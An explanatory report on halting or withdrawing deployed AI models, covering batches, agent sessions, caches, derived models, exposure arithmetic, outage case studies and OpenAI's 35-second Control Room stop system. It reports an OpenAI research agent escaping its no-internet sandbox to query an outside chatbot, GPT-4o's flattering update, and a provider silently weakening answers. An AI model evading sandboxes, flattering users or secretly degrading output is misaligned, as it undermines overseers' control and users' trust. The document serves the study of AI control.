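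Customers can cancel a batch, but it may not stop immediately. Anthropic's *Cancel a Message Batch* states that requests the system cannot interrupt may still finish, so cancelling a batch sometimes stops none of its requests. According to OpenAI's *Cancel batch*, a batch can take up to ten minutes to stop, and any partial results are kept. Cancellation also applies to the whole batch, even though each request in an Anthropic batch specifies its own model. If only some requests use the withdrawn model, cancelling the batch also loses the requests for other models. An operator would do better to reject requests for the withdrawn model individually.

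Finished batch results are old output, which Anthropic lets customers download for 29 days after creating the batch. Answers from a Fable 5 batch created on the morning of 12 June would therefore have stayed available until 11 July, ten days after the model came back.

### Agent sessions and what they have started

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its session holds the conversation and saved work. Each step needs another call to the model, so blocking the model's name stops the agent from taking further steps. On 12 June, existing Fable 5 sessions ended with an error. However, the agent's commands run on a separate machine (the environment or sandbox), which can keep working without the model.

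On OpenAI's agent service, a customer can cancel the current turn, which stops the agent but keeps the session. The customer can also delete the session, although OpenAI notes that "physical cleanup may continue asynchronously". Deleting the session doesn't stop an environment that the customer supplies. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox lifecycle*, these customers should stop accepting new input, and delete the session and shut down the machine separately. They also have to watch for machines that are still starting up. An application can start a machine automatically whenever a session needs one, so a message that arrives during the clean-up could leave a new machine running.

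Sessions on Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents don't expire after a short time as batches do. According to Anthropic's *Session operations*, a session becomes idle when it completes its work, and ends only when someone archives it or an unrecoverable error occurs. To archive or delete a running session, a customer has to send an interrupt and wait until the session is idle.

Even an idle session may have a workflow run open, and an interrupt doesn't end the run. Anthropic advises customers to send a message asking the agent to stop its runs, or to wait for them to end. After a halt, there is no model to process that message, so an operator that wants a clean stop should have these messages sent before it blocks the model's name. Otherwise, the customer can try to archive the session, which may end the run or return an error.

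Microsoft's *Stop a session* describes a request that directly terminates a hosted agent session in Foundry. Closing the window may not stop an agent running on a programmer's own computer. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* explains that background sessions in Claude Code keep running without a terminal attached.

#### Schedules

Agents can also start on a timer. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes deployments that start a new session each time a schedule fires, such as for a nightly data transfer. OpenAI's scheduled automations can either start a new session or continue an existing one. After a model is withdrawn, each session a schedule starts will fail at its first call to the model, but the schedule remains. If the model returns after three weeks, a nightly job may resume that night, even if no one remembers setting it up.

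Customers can pause or archive a scheduled deployment on Anthropic's service, but a model developer can't control schedules hosted elsewhere. Cloudflare, for example, hosts agents for other companies, stores their scheduled tasks in a database and uses its own alarms to trigger them. The customer has to clear those alarms because the model developer has no command to do so.

### Names, addresses and files that lead back to the model

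Developers often pin a version, so their software requests one exact model instead of whichever is newest. Agent services do something similar with saved agents, which are stored configurations that specify the model, instructions and tools. According to Anthropic's *Start a session*, a new session uses the latest version of the configuration by default. It then keeps a copy that Anthropic's *List Sessions* describes as a snapshot from when the session began.

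On both Anthropic's and OpenAI's services, editing a saved agent to use a substitute model affects only new sessions. OpenAI lets the customer separately change the model for later turns of an existing session, but Anthropic does not allow a mid-session change, so the customer has to start a new session. During a suspension, sessions pinned to the blocked model name do little harm because they fail. During a rollback, however, the operator may leave the newer version running for a while, and pinned sessions could keep using it long after the default has changed.

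A pinned model name works until whoever runs the channel stops accepting it, which can happen at different times on different channels. The price table in Anthropic's *Prompt caching* marks Claude Opus 4.1 as retired except on Bedrock and on the version of Google's service that Google manages. The name therefore fails on Anthropic's API but still returns new answers on two partners' clouds. That retirement was planned, but in an emergency the same difference would leave the model running on some channels after others had stopped it.

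Customers who need predictable speed can reserve capacity. Their requests may go to an endpoint with its own name, so blocking the model's public name could leave the replicas behind that endpoint producing new output. A reservation usually lasts as long as the customer pays for it. To stop the model on reserved capacity, the provider has to disable each endpoint or check which weights it uses instead of relying on its name.

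Before a program contacts an endpoint, it looks up the network address and saves it for a period that the endpoint's owner sets, often a few minutes. If an operator tried to halt a model by changing the address, programs would keep contacting the old machines until the saved address expired, or for longer if they held a connection open. The operator cannot clear these records on every customer's computer, but can avoid the problem by also refusing requests at the old machines.

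Routers inside the fleet can have outdated information too. A regional router may keep its own copy of the list of permitted models so it can work when the central control plane fails. If it misses the update that removes a model from the list, it will keep sending requests to that model. An expiry time on the list would limit the delay, with the same trade-off as expiring permissions.

*Weight files on local disks.* Copying a large model over a network takes time, so a machine may keep the weights on its own disk to restart faster. If the operator unloads the replicas and deletes only the central file, a machine that restarts could load its local copy and answer any request that reached it. The local files stay on disk until an engineer deletes them or clean-up software removes them to free space. Deleting them from every machine takes a while, so the operator should change the fleet's reload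 settings first.

### Two kinds of cache

Engineers use "cache" for two different kinds of stored data. One is the prompt cache, which holds the intermediate results (key-value, or KV, states) that replicas save while reading a conversation. It contains no answers, and OpenAI explains that the model still has to process any new input and generate a new response. Without the model's weights, the cache can't produce new output or repeat old output.

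Prompt caches also disappear quickly. Each company sets its own limits:

| Service | How long a stored prompt state lasts |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 5 minutes, or 1 hour if the customer pays more; deleted soon afterwards |
| Claude models on Bedrock (AWS) | 5 minutes or 1 hour |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | At least 30 minutes or 12 hours, and at most 24 hours |
| OpenAI's models on Azure (Microsoft) | Usually 5 to 10 idle minutes, and at most 1 hour; up to 24 hours with extended retention |

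On Anthropic's service, each use of a cached prompt renews its lifetime, but after a halt no requests reach the model, so nothing renews it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets customers clear a prompt cache manually. Anthropic holds the cached states only in memory, so it could presumably clear them by restarting the machines. OpenAI may also keep encrypted states in storage attached to the GPU machines, where they might survive a restart. There is little reason for a halt order to require faster deletion unless the privacy of the text these states represent is a concern.

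Many companies send their requests through a gateway, a program that sits between their software and the model. To save money, the gateway can store the model's replies in an answer cache and return them when someone asks the same question again. Some gateways also return a saved reply when the new question is only similar to the old one. Users may therefore still get replies that look new after the model that wrote them has been shut down everywhere.

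Answers saved in a customer's gateway cache are old output, but they can outlast anything in the developer's fleet. The customer chooses how long to keep each answer and has to clear the cache itself, since the developer may not know that the cache exists. If the developer withdrew the model because it gave dangerously wrong medical advice, the gateway could keep serving that advice to new patients for weeks. The cache can also mislead a customer who tests whether the model is off. Willison sent "hi" directly to Anthropic's API once a minute, but the same test sent through a gateway that had saved the reply would keep succeeding after the model was off.

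### An agent caught in mid-task

A hypothetical online shop uses an agent that starts work at 11:00. The agent logs in to the shop's storage account for a session that lasts 12 hours. It queues two batch jobs, one for its own model to write 10,000 product descriptions and one for a smaller model to translate customer reviews. It then starts a script that rewrites the shop's web pages one by one. At noon the developer withdraws the agent's model by rejecting requests that name it.

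| Part | Effect of rejecting the name | What stops it completely |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's session | The next call to the model fails, so the agent takes no more steps | The shop interrupts the session and archives it |
| Login | None; it remains valid until 23:00 | The shop or the storage company revokes it |
| Job for the withdrawn model | Stops if the software checks the name before each request; otherwise it may run until 11:00 the next day | The batch cancellation command |
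| Job for the smaller model | None | The batch cancellation command |
| Script | None | The shop ends the program or shuts down its machine |

The model wrote the script before noon, but the script keeps having new effects. It can use the login for another 11 hours without calling any model. Revoking the login is a good first step because it would cut off the script's access to the storage account even if nobody had found the script yet. The shop also has to look for copies of the login. On Anthropic's service, deleting a session does not delete the vaults that store credentials.

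The shop needs the session's history to find the two jobs and the script. Archiving a session on Anthropic's service preserves that history, while deleting the session erases it. Deletion also removes the session's sandbox, which would probably end a script running inside it. But a script on a machine the shop rents elsewhere would keep running, and the shop would have lost the easiest way to find it.

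If the shop has set up a fallback, another model could continue the task after noon with the same instructions and login. The developer would have withdrawn the original model, as the order required, but the agent would still be working.

Whether the shop should stop all five parts depends on the reason for the halt. If a government restricted who may use the model, translations from a different model are harmless. If the developer found that the model was inserting security holes into programs, everything the model had started would be suspect, including the script and the instructions it gave to the smaller model. The developer can block the model's name and cancel jobs on its own platform, but it cannot revoke the storage company's login or shut down the shop's rented machine. It can at least send each customer the reason for the withdrawal and a list of the sessions and jobs open when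 the model was halted.

### Fine-tuned versions

A customer who fine-tunes a model on their own examples may get a complete new set of weights, most of them close to the originals, or an adapter, which is a small file of extra numbers that works only when loaded with the original model. Both can produce new output with much of the withdrawn model's ability, and neither expires on its own.

An adapter stops working once the operator unloads the original model everywhere, but a complete fine-tuned copy doesn't need the original file and will keep running until someone stops it separately. Both usually have their own names, so before an emergency the operator needs to have recorded which models came from which weights.

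If a model is halted because of a problem in its weights, the order should normally cover fine-tuned versions too. Further training on a company's invoices is unlikely to remove a model's skill at hacking, and it may weaken the safeguards. California's vetoed SB 1047 took a similar approach.

A halt order that covers derived models has to identify the exact version they came from. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made GPT-4o too flattering, was one of several versions of that model. A customer who had fine-tuned the November 2024 version did not have the faulty weights, so an order against "GPT-4o and all its derivatives" would have stopped that customer's model for no benefit. If the fault is in a filter outside the model, a fine-tuned version needs to stop only if it relies on the same filter.

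### Models trained on its answers

A developer can also train a second model on the first model's answers, a process called distillation. Companies use it to make smaller, cheaper models that imitate larger ones. The smaller model has its own weights, so it would keep working if every copy of the larger one disappeared. Its answers are new output, but they are not residual service because they do not come from the withdrawn model.

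The argument for including models trained on the halted model's outputs in a halt order is that they may have learned the capability or behavior that prompted it. A model trained on thousands of examples of skilled hacking could be dangerous even though it contains none of the original weights, and a model trained on sycophantic answers may become sycophantic. If a government wants to remove a capability from the market, it makes little difference to the public which model supplies it.

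Extending the order to every model trained on the withdrawn model's output would be difficult in practice. Nobody has a complete list of these models, because customers save, publish and share the answers, and developers later collect them from the web. The withdrawn model's influence also varies widely, since one model may have learned mainly from its answers while another was trained on only a few of its paragraphs among trillions of words. An order covering all of them could reach much of the industry without making anyone safer.

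A halt order can reasonably leave derived models running at first while treating them as possibly faulty. The developer knows which of its own models it trained on the withdrawn one, so the order could require it to list them quickly, test them for the same fault and withdraw those that have it. For other companies' derived models, the authority would need evidence about each model's own behaviour.

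The order could also forbid further training on stored answers, since a customer might download batch results during the halt and use them to train a new model. That ban would be hard to enforce outside the developer's own systems, but the developer could suspend downloads of the withdrawn model's batch results. Doing so would also withhold harmless work that customers have already paid for.

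## How long a withdrawal takes, and when speed does harm

A faulty model keeps answering while people notice the fault, decide what to do, tell everyone who runs the model, and change what the machines run. Answers and jobs already in progress then have to finish or fail. A company can be very fast at one of these steps and still take days overall.

### Where the time goes

*Noticing* runs from the first bad answer until someone responsible for the model knows that something is wrong. *Deciding* includes finding the cause, choosing a remedy and getting permission to use it. *Transmitting* passes the order from those who decided to those who operate the machines, who may work for another company. *Carrying out* is the change itself, such as a new entry in the control plane or a reload of old weights. *Draining* lasts until the remaining answers, sessions and queued jobs have stopped.

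OpenAI published enough dates to time most of these stages for the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025.

| Stage | What happened | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and knew by Sunday 27 April that the model was misbehaving | 2 days, or 3 from the first users |
| Deciding | OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began the rollback on Monday 28 April | Up to 1 day |
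| Transmitting | OpenAI ran the product itself and mentions no separate step | Probably very short |
| Carrying out | OpenAI returned all users to the previous version | About 24 hours |
| Draining | OpenAI gives no separate figure | Unknown |

Noticing the problem and deciding to roll back took about three days from the end of the release, or four days from when the first users got the model. The rollback itself took one day. The time before it can't be divided cleanly between noticing and deciding, because some employees may have been sure of the problem before Sunday.

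A rough calculation shows how little a faster rollback would have achieved. Suppose traffic was steady, and the release and the rollback each moved users across evenly over one day. On the release day, the new version gave half a day's worth of answers. It gave three full days' worth before the rollback began and another half during it, which makes four in all. An instant rollback on Monday would have prevented one eighth of the flattering version's answers. Starting the same slow rollback a day earlier would have prevented a quarter. (This ignores the new prompt, which made the answers from Sunday night onwards less harmful.)

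With Fable 5, Amazon's researchers noticed the problem and the US government made much of the decision before Anthropic received any order. Willison measured 4 hours and 38 minutes from the order to the first refusal, which leaves out that earlier work. Comparing this figure with the five days of the GPT-4o episode therefore doesn't show that Anthropic works faster than OpenAI.

### Counting answers instead of hours

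Channels close at different times and carry different amounts of traffic, so hours alone do not show how much a withdrawn model was still used. A better measure is exposure, the number of requests the model serves after the halt order. For each channel, multiply the rate of requests r by the time t until that channel stops, then add up the results:

E = r₁t₁ + r₂t₂ + … + rₙtₙ

A hypothetical model receives one million requests an hour. The developer's own channels carry 70% of them and stop serving the model five minutes after the withdrawal order. A large cloud partner carries 20% and stops after two hours. A second partner carries the remaining 10% and stops after 12 hours, because its staff don't read the message until the next morning.

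| Channel | Requests per hour | Time until cut-off | Requests served after the order | Share of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 700,000 | 5 minutes | 58,333 | 3.5% |
| Large partner | 200,000 | 2 hours | 400,000 | 24.1% |
| Slow partner | 100,000 | 12 hours | 1,200,000 | 72.4% |
| All | 1,000,000 | | 1,658,333 | 100% |

The model serves about 1.66 million requests after the order, and the slowest tenth of its traffic accounts for 72% of them.

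The developer could truthfully say that it stopped the model within five minutes for most users. But if every channel had closed that quickly, the model would have served only about 83,000 requests, a twentieth of the actual number. A plain average of the three cut-off times is 4 hours and 42 minutes, which would imply 4.7 million requests, almost three times the actual number. Weighting the average by traffic gives 1 hour and 40 minutes, which produces the right total. However, no channel closed at that time, and the average doesn't show that one partner was responsible for most of the exposure.

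For the same reason, engineers may work on the wrong delay. Eliminating the developer's five-minute delay would prevent 58,333 requests. Getting the slow partner to act 35 minutes sooner would prevent the same number, and might require only an emergency phone number that someone answers at night.

The example also assumes that customers who lose one channel don't move to another. Gateways that buy the same model from several suppliers can move them automatically. If a tenth of the developer's traffic, 70,000 requests an hour, switched to the slow partner after five minutes, the model would serve another 834,000 requests before that partner stopped, raising the total by half to about 2.5 million. A developer can reduce this risk by asking all partners to stop before it closes its own channels, if asking takes only minutes.

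Exposure counts every answer equally, although some do far more harm than others. It may therefore be better to start by closing a small channel without safety classifiers, such as the one for Mythos 5, even if it adds little to total exposure.

### Two changes that reached every machine at once

Two of the largest internet outages of 2025 began with changes that spread within seconds. A command that reaches every machine that quickly may reduce exposure if slow channels cause most of it, but it could also cause an outage.

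The first happened at Google Cloud on 12 June 2025. Ventrata's notice *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report in full. The outage disrupted Ventrata's checkout and payment systems. Before Google serves a request to one of its APIs, a program called Service Control checks that the customer has permission and is within its quota. Each region runs its own copy of the program, but Google replicates the policy data used in these checks around the world almost instantly.

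On 29 May Google added a new quota check to Service Control. It released the code region by region and saw no problem, because no policy used the new check yet. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, someone added a policy that contained blank fields. The policy reached every region within seconds. The new code could not handle the blank fields, so Service Control repeatedly crashed and restarted in every region.

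Google had built an emergency off switch, or "red button", for the new check. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, but the switch was not ready to roll out until about 25 minutes after the start, and the rollout finished within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, a large region in Iowa, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read from. Google had to limit how many started at once and send some traffic to other databases.

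According to Google's first account, which TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025) reproduces, all regions except us-central1 had recovered by 12:48, about two hours after the outage began. The off switch had therefore been in place for over an hour before the last of these regions recovered. Some Google products took longer, and ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that the knock-on effects lasted until after 6pm.

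The second outage struck Cloudflare, which carries traffic for other companies' websites, on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare sends all its machines a new file every few minutes to help them tell automated visitors from people (Cloudflare, 2025). It has to update the file quickly because attackers keep changing their methods. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query that builds the file began listing some entries more than once. The file normally had about 60 entries. The bad version exceeded the software's limit of 200, and the machines that loaded it began returning errors.

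The cause was hard to find because the network kept recovering and failing again. Only part of the database had the new permissions, so every five minutes it produced either a good file or a bad one. Engineers suspected an attack, which looked more likely when Cloudflare's public status page, hosted on other companies' machines, coincidentally went down too.

| Time since the outage began | Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 |
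|---|---|---|
| Engineers start investigating | Within 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| They are confident of the cause | Within 10 minutes | About 2 hours 9 minutes |
| The remedy has reached the whole network | Within 40 minutes | About 3 hours |
| The slowest part has recovered | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | About 5 hours 40 minutes |

As with GPT-4o, Cloudflare's engineers spent much longer working out what to do than doing it. After testing an older copy of the file, they sent it to the whole network in six minutes. They used the same fast route that had spread the bad file; a slower one would have limited the damage but also delayed the repair.

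Google responded by promising to send out global data in steps, with enough time between them to detect problems. Cloudflare promised "more global kill switches". These plans are compatible, because a change that adds something new should spread slowly while its effects are unknown, but a command that only turns something off can spread quickly if engineers have used it before and know what else it will affect.

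### What a short check costs

An operator can halt a model in stages, just as it would release one. It first blocks the model in one region, confirms that the model has stopped there and that other models still work, and then blocks it everywhere.

In the invented example, suppose the developer first blocks the model in regions with 5% of its own traffic and watches them for ten minutes. The other 95% keeps running for those ten minutes, which adds

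0.95 × 700,000 × 10/60 ≈ 111,000 requests.

This raises total exposure by about 7%. To judge whether the check is worth it, the developer needs to estimate the harm that could occur without it. Suppose an unchecked command has a 1% chance of causing a three-hour outage of the company's other models, which receive three million requests an hour. The expected loss is 0.01 × 3 × 3,000,000 = 90,000 failed requests.

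With these numbers, the two harms are about equal if an answer from the withdrawn model is about as harmful as a failed request to another model. The check is clearly worthwhile if the model's fault is wordiness, but not if it gives usable instructions for an attack, because a single answer could do more damage than thousands of failed requests. The 1% is a guess, and the operator can lower the actual figure by regularly blocking a test model that no customer uses, in every region, so that the code has been run before an emergency. Google's region-by-region release missed the fault because the new check never ran during the release.

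### Overload, at the halt and on the return

Google's report calls what happened in Iowa a "herd effect", in which many programs make the same demand at the same moment. Engineers usually prevent this with randomised exponential backoff, which Service Control lacked. With backoff, a program waits about twice as long after each failure, plus or minus a random amount, so that the attempts spread out. Cloudflare had a milder form of the same problem after it restored the file, when a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed its dashboard from 14:40 to 15:30.

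A halt can itself cause a surge in requests. If customers' programs retry each refused request three times, a million requests an hour become four million. Refusing a request takes far less computing than answering it, but the systems that check names and accounts still have to handle them all. The error code affects how many programs retry. Programs commonly retry after error 503, which means a service is temporarily unavailable, and give up after error 404. Anthropic's API answered requests for Fable 5 with 404, which probably kept retries down.

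Customers may also redirect their requests to another model all at once, and that model's replicas may not be able to handle them. An operator that has time can move users to the substitute in groups. In an emergency, it can immediately refuse requests to the withdrawn model and reject some requests to the substitute until more replicas have loaded.

Restoring service is easier to slow down than withdrawing a model, because a delay in restoring it does not add to exposure. Replicas that all load the same file at once can overload the storage system, and waiting customers and scheduled jobs may all start within minutes of an announcement. Reopening one channel or group of customers at a time avoids both problems.

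### A stop command that works during an outage

Both outages also disabled some of the tools people needed to respond. Google posted its first public notice about an hour after the crashes began, because its status page depended on the systems that had failed. Some customers ran their monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too. Cloudflare's dashboard mostly worked, but most customers could not log in because the login page used a Cloudflare product that had stopped working.

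A halt command that relies on the same login, policy data and network as other systems could fail in the same outage. That would be especially serious if the model itself, or someone attacking the company, had caused the outage. The operator needs a second route, with its own login and as few shared parts as possible, that can tell the machines directly to stop answering or unload the weights. Staff at each partner also need a way to receive an order when email and the usual support system are down.

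Engineers also have to choose what happens when a machine cannot reach the system that checks permissions. If the check "fails open", the machine serves the request anyway. Google plans to make Service Control work this way, which is reasonable for quotas, since letting a customer exceed a limit for an hour does little harm. But if a withdrawal relied on such a check, a fault in the control plane could switch the model back on. If the check "fails closed", the machine refuses the request. The withdrawn model stays off, but even a small fault also stops every other model that relies on the same check.

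Each router can avoid this by keeping its latest list of withdrawn models. When it loses contact with the control plane, it refuses requests for the models on that list and continues to serve the rest. The failure then doesn't bring back a withdrawn model or interrupt the others. It can still keep the router from receiving notice of a new withdrawal, which is one more reason for the second route.

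### Is refusing one model different?

An engineer might object that these outages have little bearing on withdrawing a model. Service Control checks requests for many products, and Cloudflare's file affected much of its network. Adding one name to a list of unavailable models is a much smaller change. A mistyped name would stop the wrong model or none at all, and either mistake is easy to correct. Operators also do this whenever they retire an old model, so the code has run many times.

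The suspension of Fable 5 supports this view, since Anthropic's other models stayed on sale throughout. But a small change can still have large effects. Google's outage began with a single policy, which was dangerous because every region read it and the software could not handle a blank field. A list of withdrawn models is also data that every router reads, so the software has to check each new version before using it, and keep the old one if the new one fails the check.

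A change meant for safety can accidentally stop models that have nothing wrong with them. On 27 February 2026, Google changed the settings of a filtering service that all Gemini models share. Google Cloud (2026) reported that some requests then triggered a fault that reduced the filter's capacity, and customers in the United States and on the global endpoint received errors from every model in the Gemini API. Automated monitoring alerted engineers after 17 minutes. They restored the old settings and added capacity, and service returned to normal 1 hour and 58 minutes after the incident began. An operator that tried to halt one model by changing a shared filter would run the same risk. It can avoid this by setting the router to reject requests for that model instead.

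The objection is largely right about refusing requests for the model, provided that operators use a tested route and the software rejects malformed lists. It does not apply to the rest of a withdrawal, because unloading thousands of replicas, loading a substitute and moving traffic to it all change how the whole service uses its machines. The operator can refuse requests for the model within minutes and reorganise the fleet over the following hours, unless an internal tool or an intruder could still reach the replicas.

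In a rollback, the operator can't separate these steps without interrupting the service, unless the old version is already loaded. OpenAI's slow, careful rollback was defensible because the model was flattering users and a new prompt had already reduced its worst behaviour. The same pace would have been a bad choice for a model that was helping people to break into hospitals, because shutting it off for a day would do less harm than letting it keep giving dangerous answers.

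### What OpenAI can stop in 35 seconds

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that it has a central system that can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds, a far shorter stopping time than either of the main cases suggests. This is the time needed to halt a job, not to withdraw a public model.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment to employees, and external deployment to the public. A Japanese news report on the statement, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), places the 35-second stop in the research stage. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system of the same name that covers "every research inference workload". These workloads include running agents to train and test models, and processing data, and none of them serves a customer.

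*OpenAI部署AI“控制室*, a 2026 article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how Control Room stops a job. A monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identification number. The next time the job requests output from a model, the inference engine checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. Because the check is in the engine, it works even if the researcher who wrote the job never gave it a stop function.

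The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the engine caches recent permissions for a short time instead of checking every request. As with expiring permissions for a partner's replicas, the average delay is shorter than the maximum. It is about 17 to 18 seconds if the permissions expire at evenly spread times. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. That would probably make the engines depend more on Control Room, since they would need a current answer from it for each request.

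Control Room also fails closed. If it breaks down or someone tampers with it, the engines reject all the research jobs it covers until it is working again. Researchers can tolerate these interruptions better than the public could. In a service with over a billion weekly users, the same rule would turn every failure of the stop system into a worldwide outage.

OpenAI's public services use different, more centralised systems. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI already has ways to take down a public deployment and handle emergencies, but does not say how long either takes. A centralised service may well be quick to stop, though Microsoft would still have to stop the copies on Azure. Control Room stops jobs on OpenAI's own research infrastructure, where no partner has to receive or carry out an order.

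Even if a developer could match the 35 seconds on its own public channels, most of the exposure could remain. In the invented example, cutting the developer's delay from five minutes to 35 seconds would prevent about 52,000 of the 1.66 million requests, or 3%. Nearly all the rest would get through elsewhere before the developer and its partners stopped the traffic there, and a few would still get through during the 35 seconds.

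People can also take much longer to decide to stop a model than the system takes to stop it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that.

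## What users lose and what replaces the model

When an operator withdraws a model, requests for it keep arriving. The operator can refuse them, answer them with an older model, or send them to another company's model. It can also keep the withdrawn model running for a few users who would suffer most without it.

| Choice | What the end user sees | What the customer's engineers see |
|---|---|---|
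| Return an error | A broken feature, or a message if the app has one | The failure, at once |
| Answer with an older model | Often nothing, unless the app shows a notice | Only what the provider reports in its responses or logs |
| Answer with another company's model | Often nothing | A new supplier, if they set up the switch themselves |
| Keep a narrow service | No change for users on the list; an error for everyone else | The same |

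Returning an error disrupts users the most, but it makes clear that the model is unavailable. Anthropic's API did this on 12 June with a message recommending Opus 4.8, and each customer had to decide whether to switch.

An older model keeps the service going, but it may have the same fault. After the suspension, Anthropic tested the models it had left on sale. Opus 4.8 could find the same software vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found, and even the smaller Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in showing that Fable 5 posed no special danger. But if the tests were right, the error message directed customers to a model with the ability that had prompted the order. An operator that withdraws a model for a dangerous ability should test the substitute for the same ability.

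Switching to another company's model helps when a fault affects all of a developer's models, but it sends the customer's data to a company the customer may never have approved. So the customer, or a gateway acting on its instructions, usually has to arrange the switch in advance.

Limiting service to selected users suits a model that is dangerous only if the wrong people use it. The government did this when it let selected American organisations resume using Mythos 5 before anyone else. It doesn't help when a model gives everyone bad answers. The replicas also stay loaded, so the operator has to guard the remaining access against stolen accounts. Companies offer similar limited access in planned retirements. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that lets enterprise and education customers keep some older models for a limited time while they adapt.

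### Why silent replacement breaks software

Developers write and test their software around how a particular model responds. A program that reads invoices might work only if the model returns a bare number. If a substitute model returns "The total is 410 euros", the program may crash, and an engineer will notice. If the substitute returns the amount before tax, the program will keep running and pay the wrong sum.

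Small differences in accuracy at each step add up in long tasks. Suppose an agent needs ten steps to finish a job, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. If its model gets each step right 99% of the time, the agent finishes 0.99^10, or about 90%, of its jobs. Switching to a substitute that gets each step right 95% of the time lowers that to about 60%. A customer who knew of the change could add checks or stop the agent, but one who didn't would probably spend days looking for a fault in its own code.

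Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, without telling users, weakened Fable 5's answers to some requests about building AI models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't.

A provider can avoid most of the harm by stating in every response which model produced it, and by letting each customer choose beforehand between a substitute model and an error. A customer that drafts marketing copy will usually want the substitute, but one that calculates drug doses should probably want the error.

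### Whether the substitute can take the load

A substitute model also needs enough loaded replicas to handle the extra requests. Suppose models A and B each have 100 replicas, and each replica can answer 1,000 requests an hour. Both models run at 70% of capacity, so each answers 70,000 requests an hour. The operator then halts A. Half of A's requests move to B, and the rest go elsewhere or stop. B now receives 105,000 requests an hour but can answer only 100,000.

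B now receives 105,000 requests an hour and can answer 100,000, so after four hours 20,000 requests are waiting and a new one takes 12 minutes to reach a replica. Most people would have given up by then, and some would have sent the request again, lengthening the queue. The operator would do better to refuse 5,000 requests an hour on arrival, starting with batch jobs that can wait.

For two equal fleets running at load u, a substitute that takes over a share d of the other model's requests runs at

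u × (1 + d).

At a load of u, it can accept a share of at most 1/u − 1 without exceeding its capacity. At 70% load, that is 43%, slightly less than the half that B received.

Halting A also frees its machines, though. If a group of chips that held one replica of A can hold one replica of B, the operator can reload some of them:

| Machines reloaded with B | Replicas of B | Load on B |
|---|---|---|
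| None | 100 | 105% |
| 10 groups | 110 | 95% |
| 50 groups | 150 | 70% |
| All 100 groups | 200 | 52.5% |

Reloading half of A's machines with B is enough to return B to its earlier load of 70%. If the operator reloads ten groups at a time and each batch takes 15 minutes, the overload ends after the first batch, with 1,250 requests waiting, and B is back at 70% after 75 minutes.

Real fleets are usually harder to rebalance than this. If A had 200 replicas at the same load, sending half its requests to B would push B to 140% of capacity before any machines were reloaded. Some of the freed machines may belong to a cloud partner, which has to reload them itself. And if the requests go to another company's model, the first company keeps the freed machines, so the rival faces demand at 105% of its capacity until it finds more chips.

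The events of June 2026 were only a mild test of fallback capacity. Most of Fable 5's customers had presumably used older Claude models until a few days earlier, so Anthropic probably still had most of the capacity to serve them on those models.

### What the June suspension cost

Neither Anthropic nor its customers have published a measured loss from the suspension. Anthropic's prospectus, the document for investors that precedes a public sale of shares, is the closest thing to an official account. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the prospectus lists the June order as the kind of event that could happen again and cause "significant reputational harm". The prospectus's warning about "material revenue losses" concerns the federal measures against the company in February.

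Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to Financial Times figures cited by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. These figures can't show how much faster revenue would have grown without the suspension. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter, a growth rate that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls slow for the company. He blames strong rivals, the poor reception of several Opus models and Fable's data-retention rule, and does not mention the suspension. The suspension fell in the second quarter, so third-quarter revenue could reflect only its after-effects.

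A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of the direct loss. Willison also quotes the payments company Ramp, whose billing data from 70,000 businesses put Fable 5 at 8.0% of their spending on Anthropic's models in July. At May's rate Anthropic took in about $129 million a day. If Fable would have earned 8% of that for 19 days, the suspension cost at most

0.08 × 19 × $129 million ≈ $196 million,

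assuming that no customer bought another Claude model instead. Ramp's ten listed models cover only 63% of the spending. If the rest divides the same way, Fable's share is nearly 13% and the figure about $310 million. Either amount is less than 2% of the following quarter's revenue. The true loss was probably smaller, because many customers must have moved to Opus 4.8, for which Anthropic charged half as much per word of output. On the other hand, demand just after a launch may be higher than in July.

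Forecasters expected little lasting damage to Anthropic. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) kept its central estimate of the company's annual revenue in May 2027 at $93 billion. It lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would sell shares to the public before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%, mainly because regulators might ask for more detail about the order. Anthropic priced the sale on 18 November, earlier than the forecast's central date.

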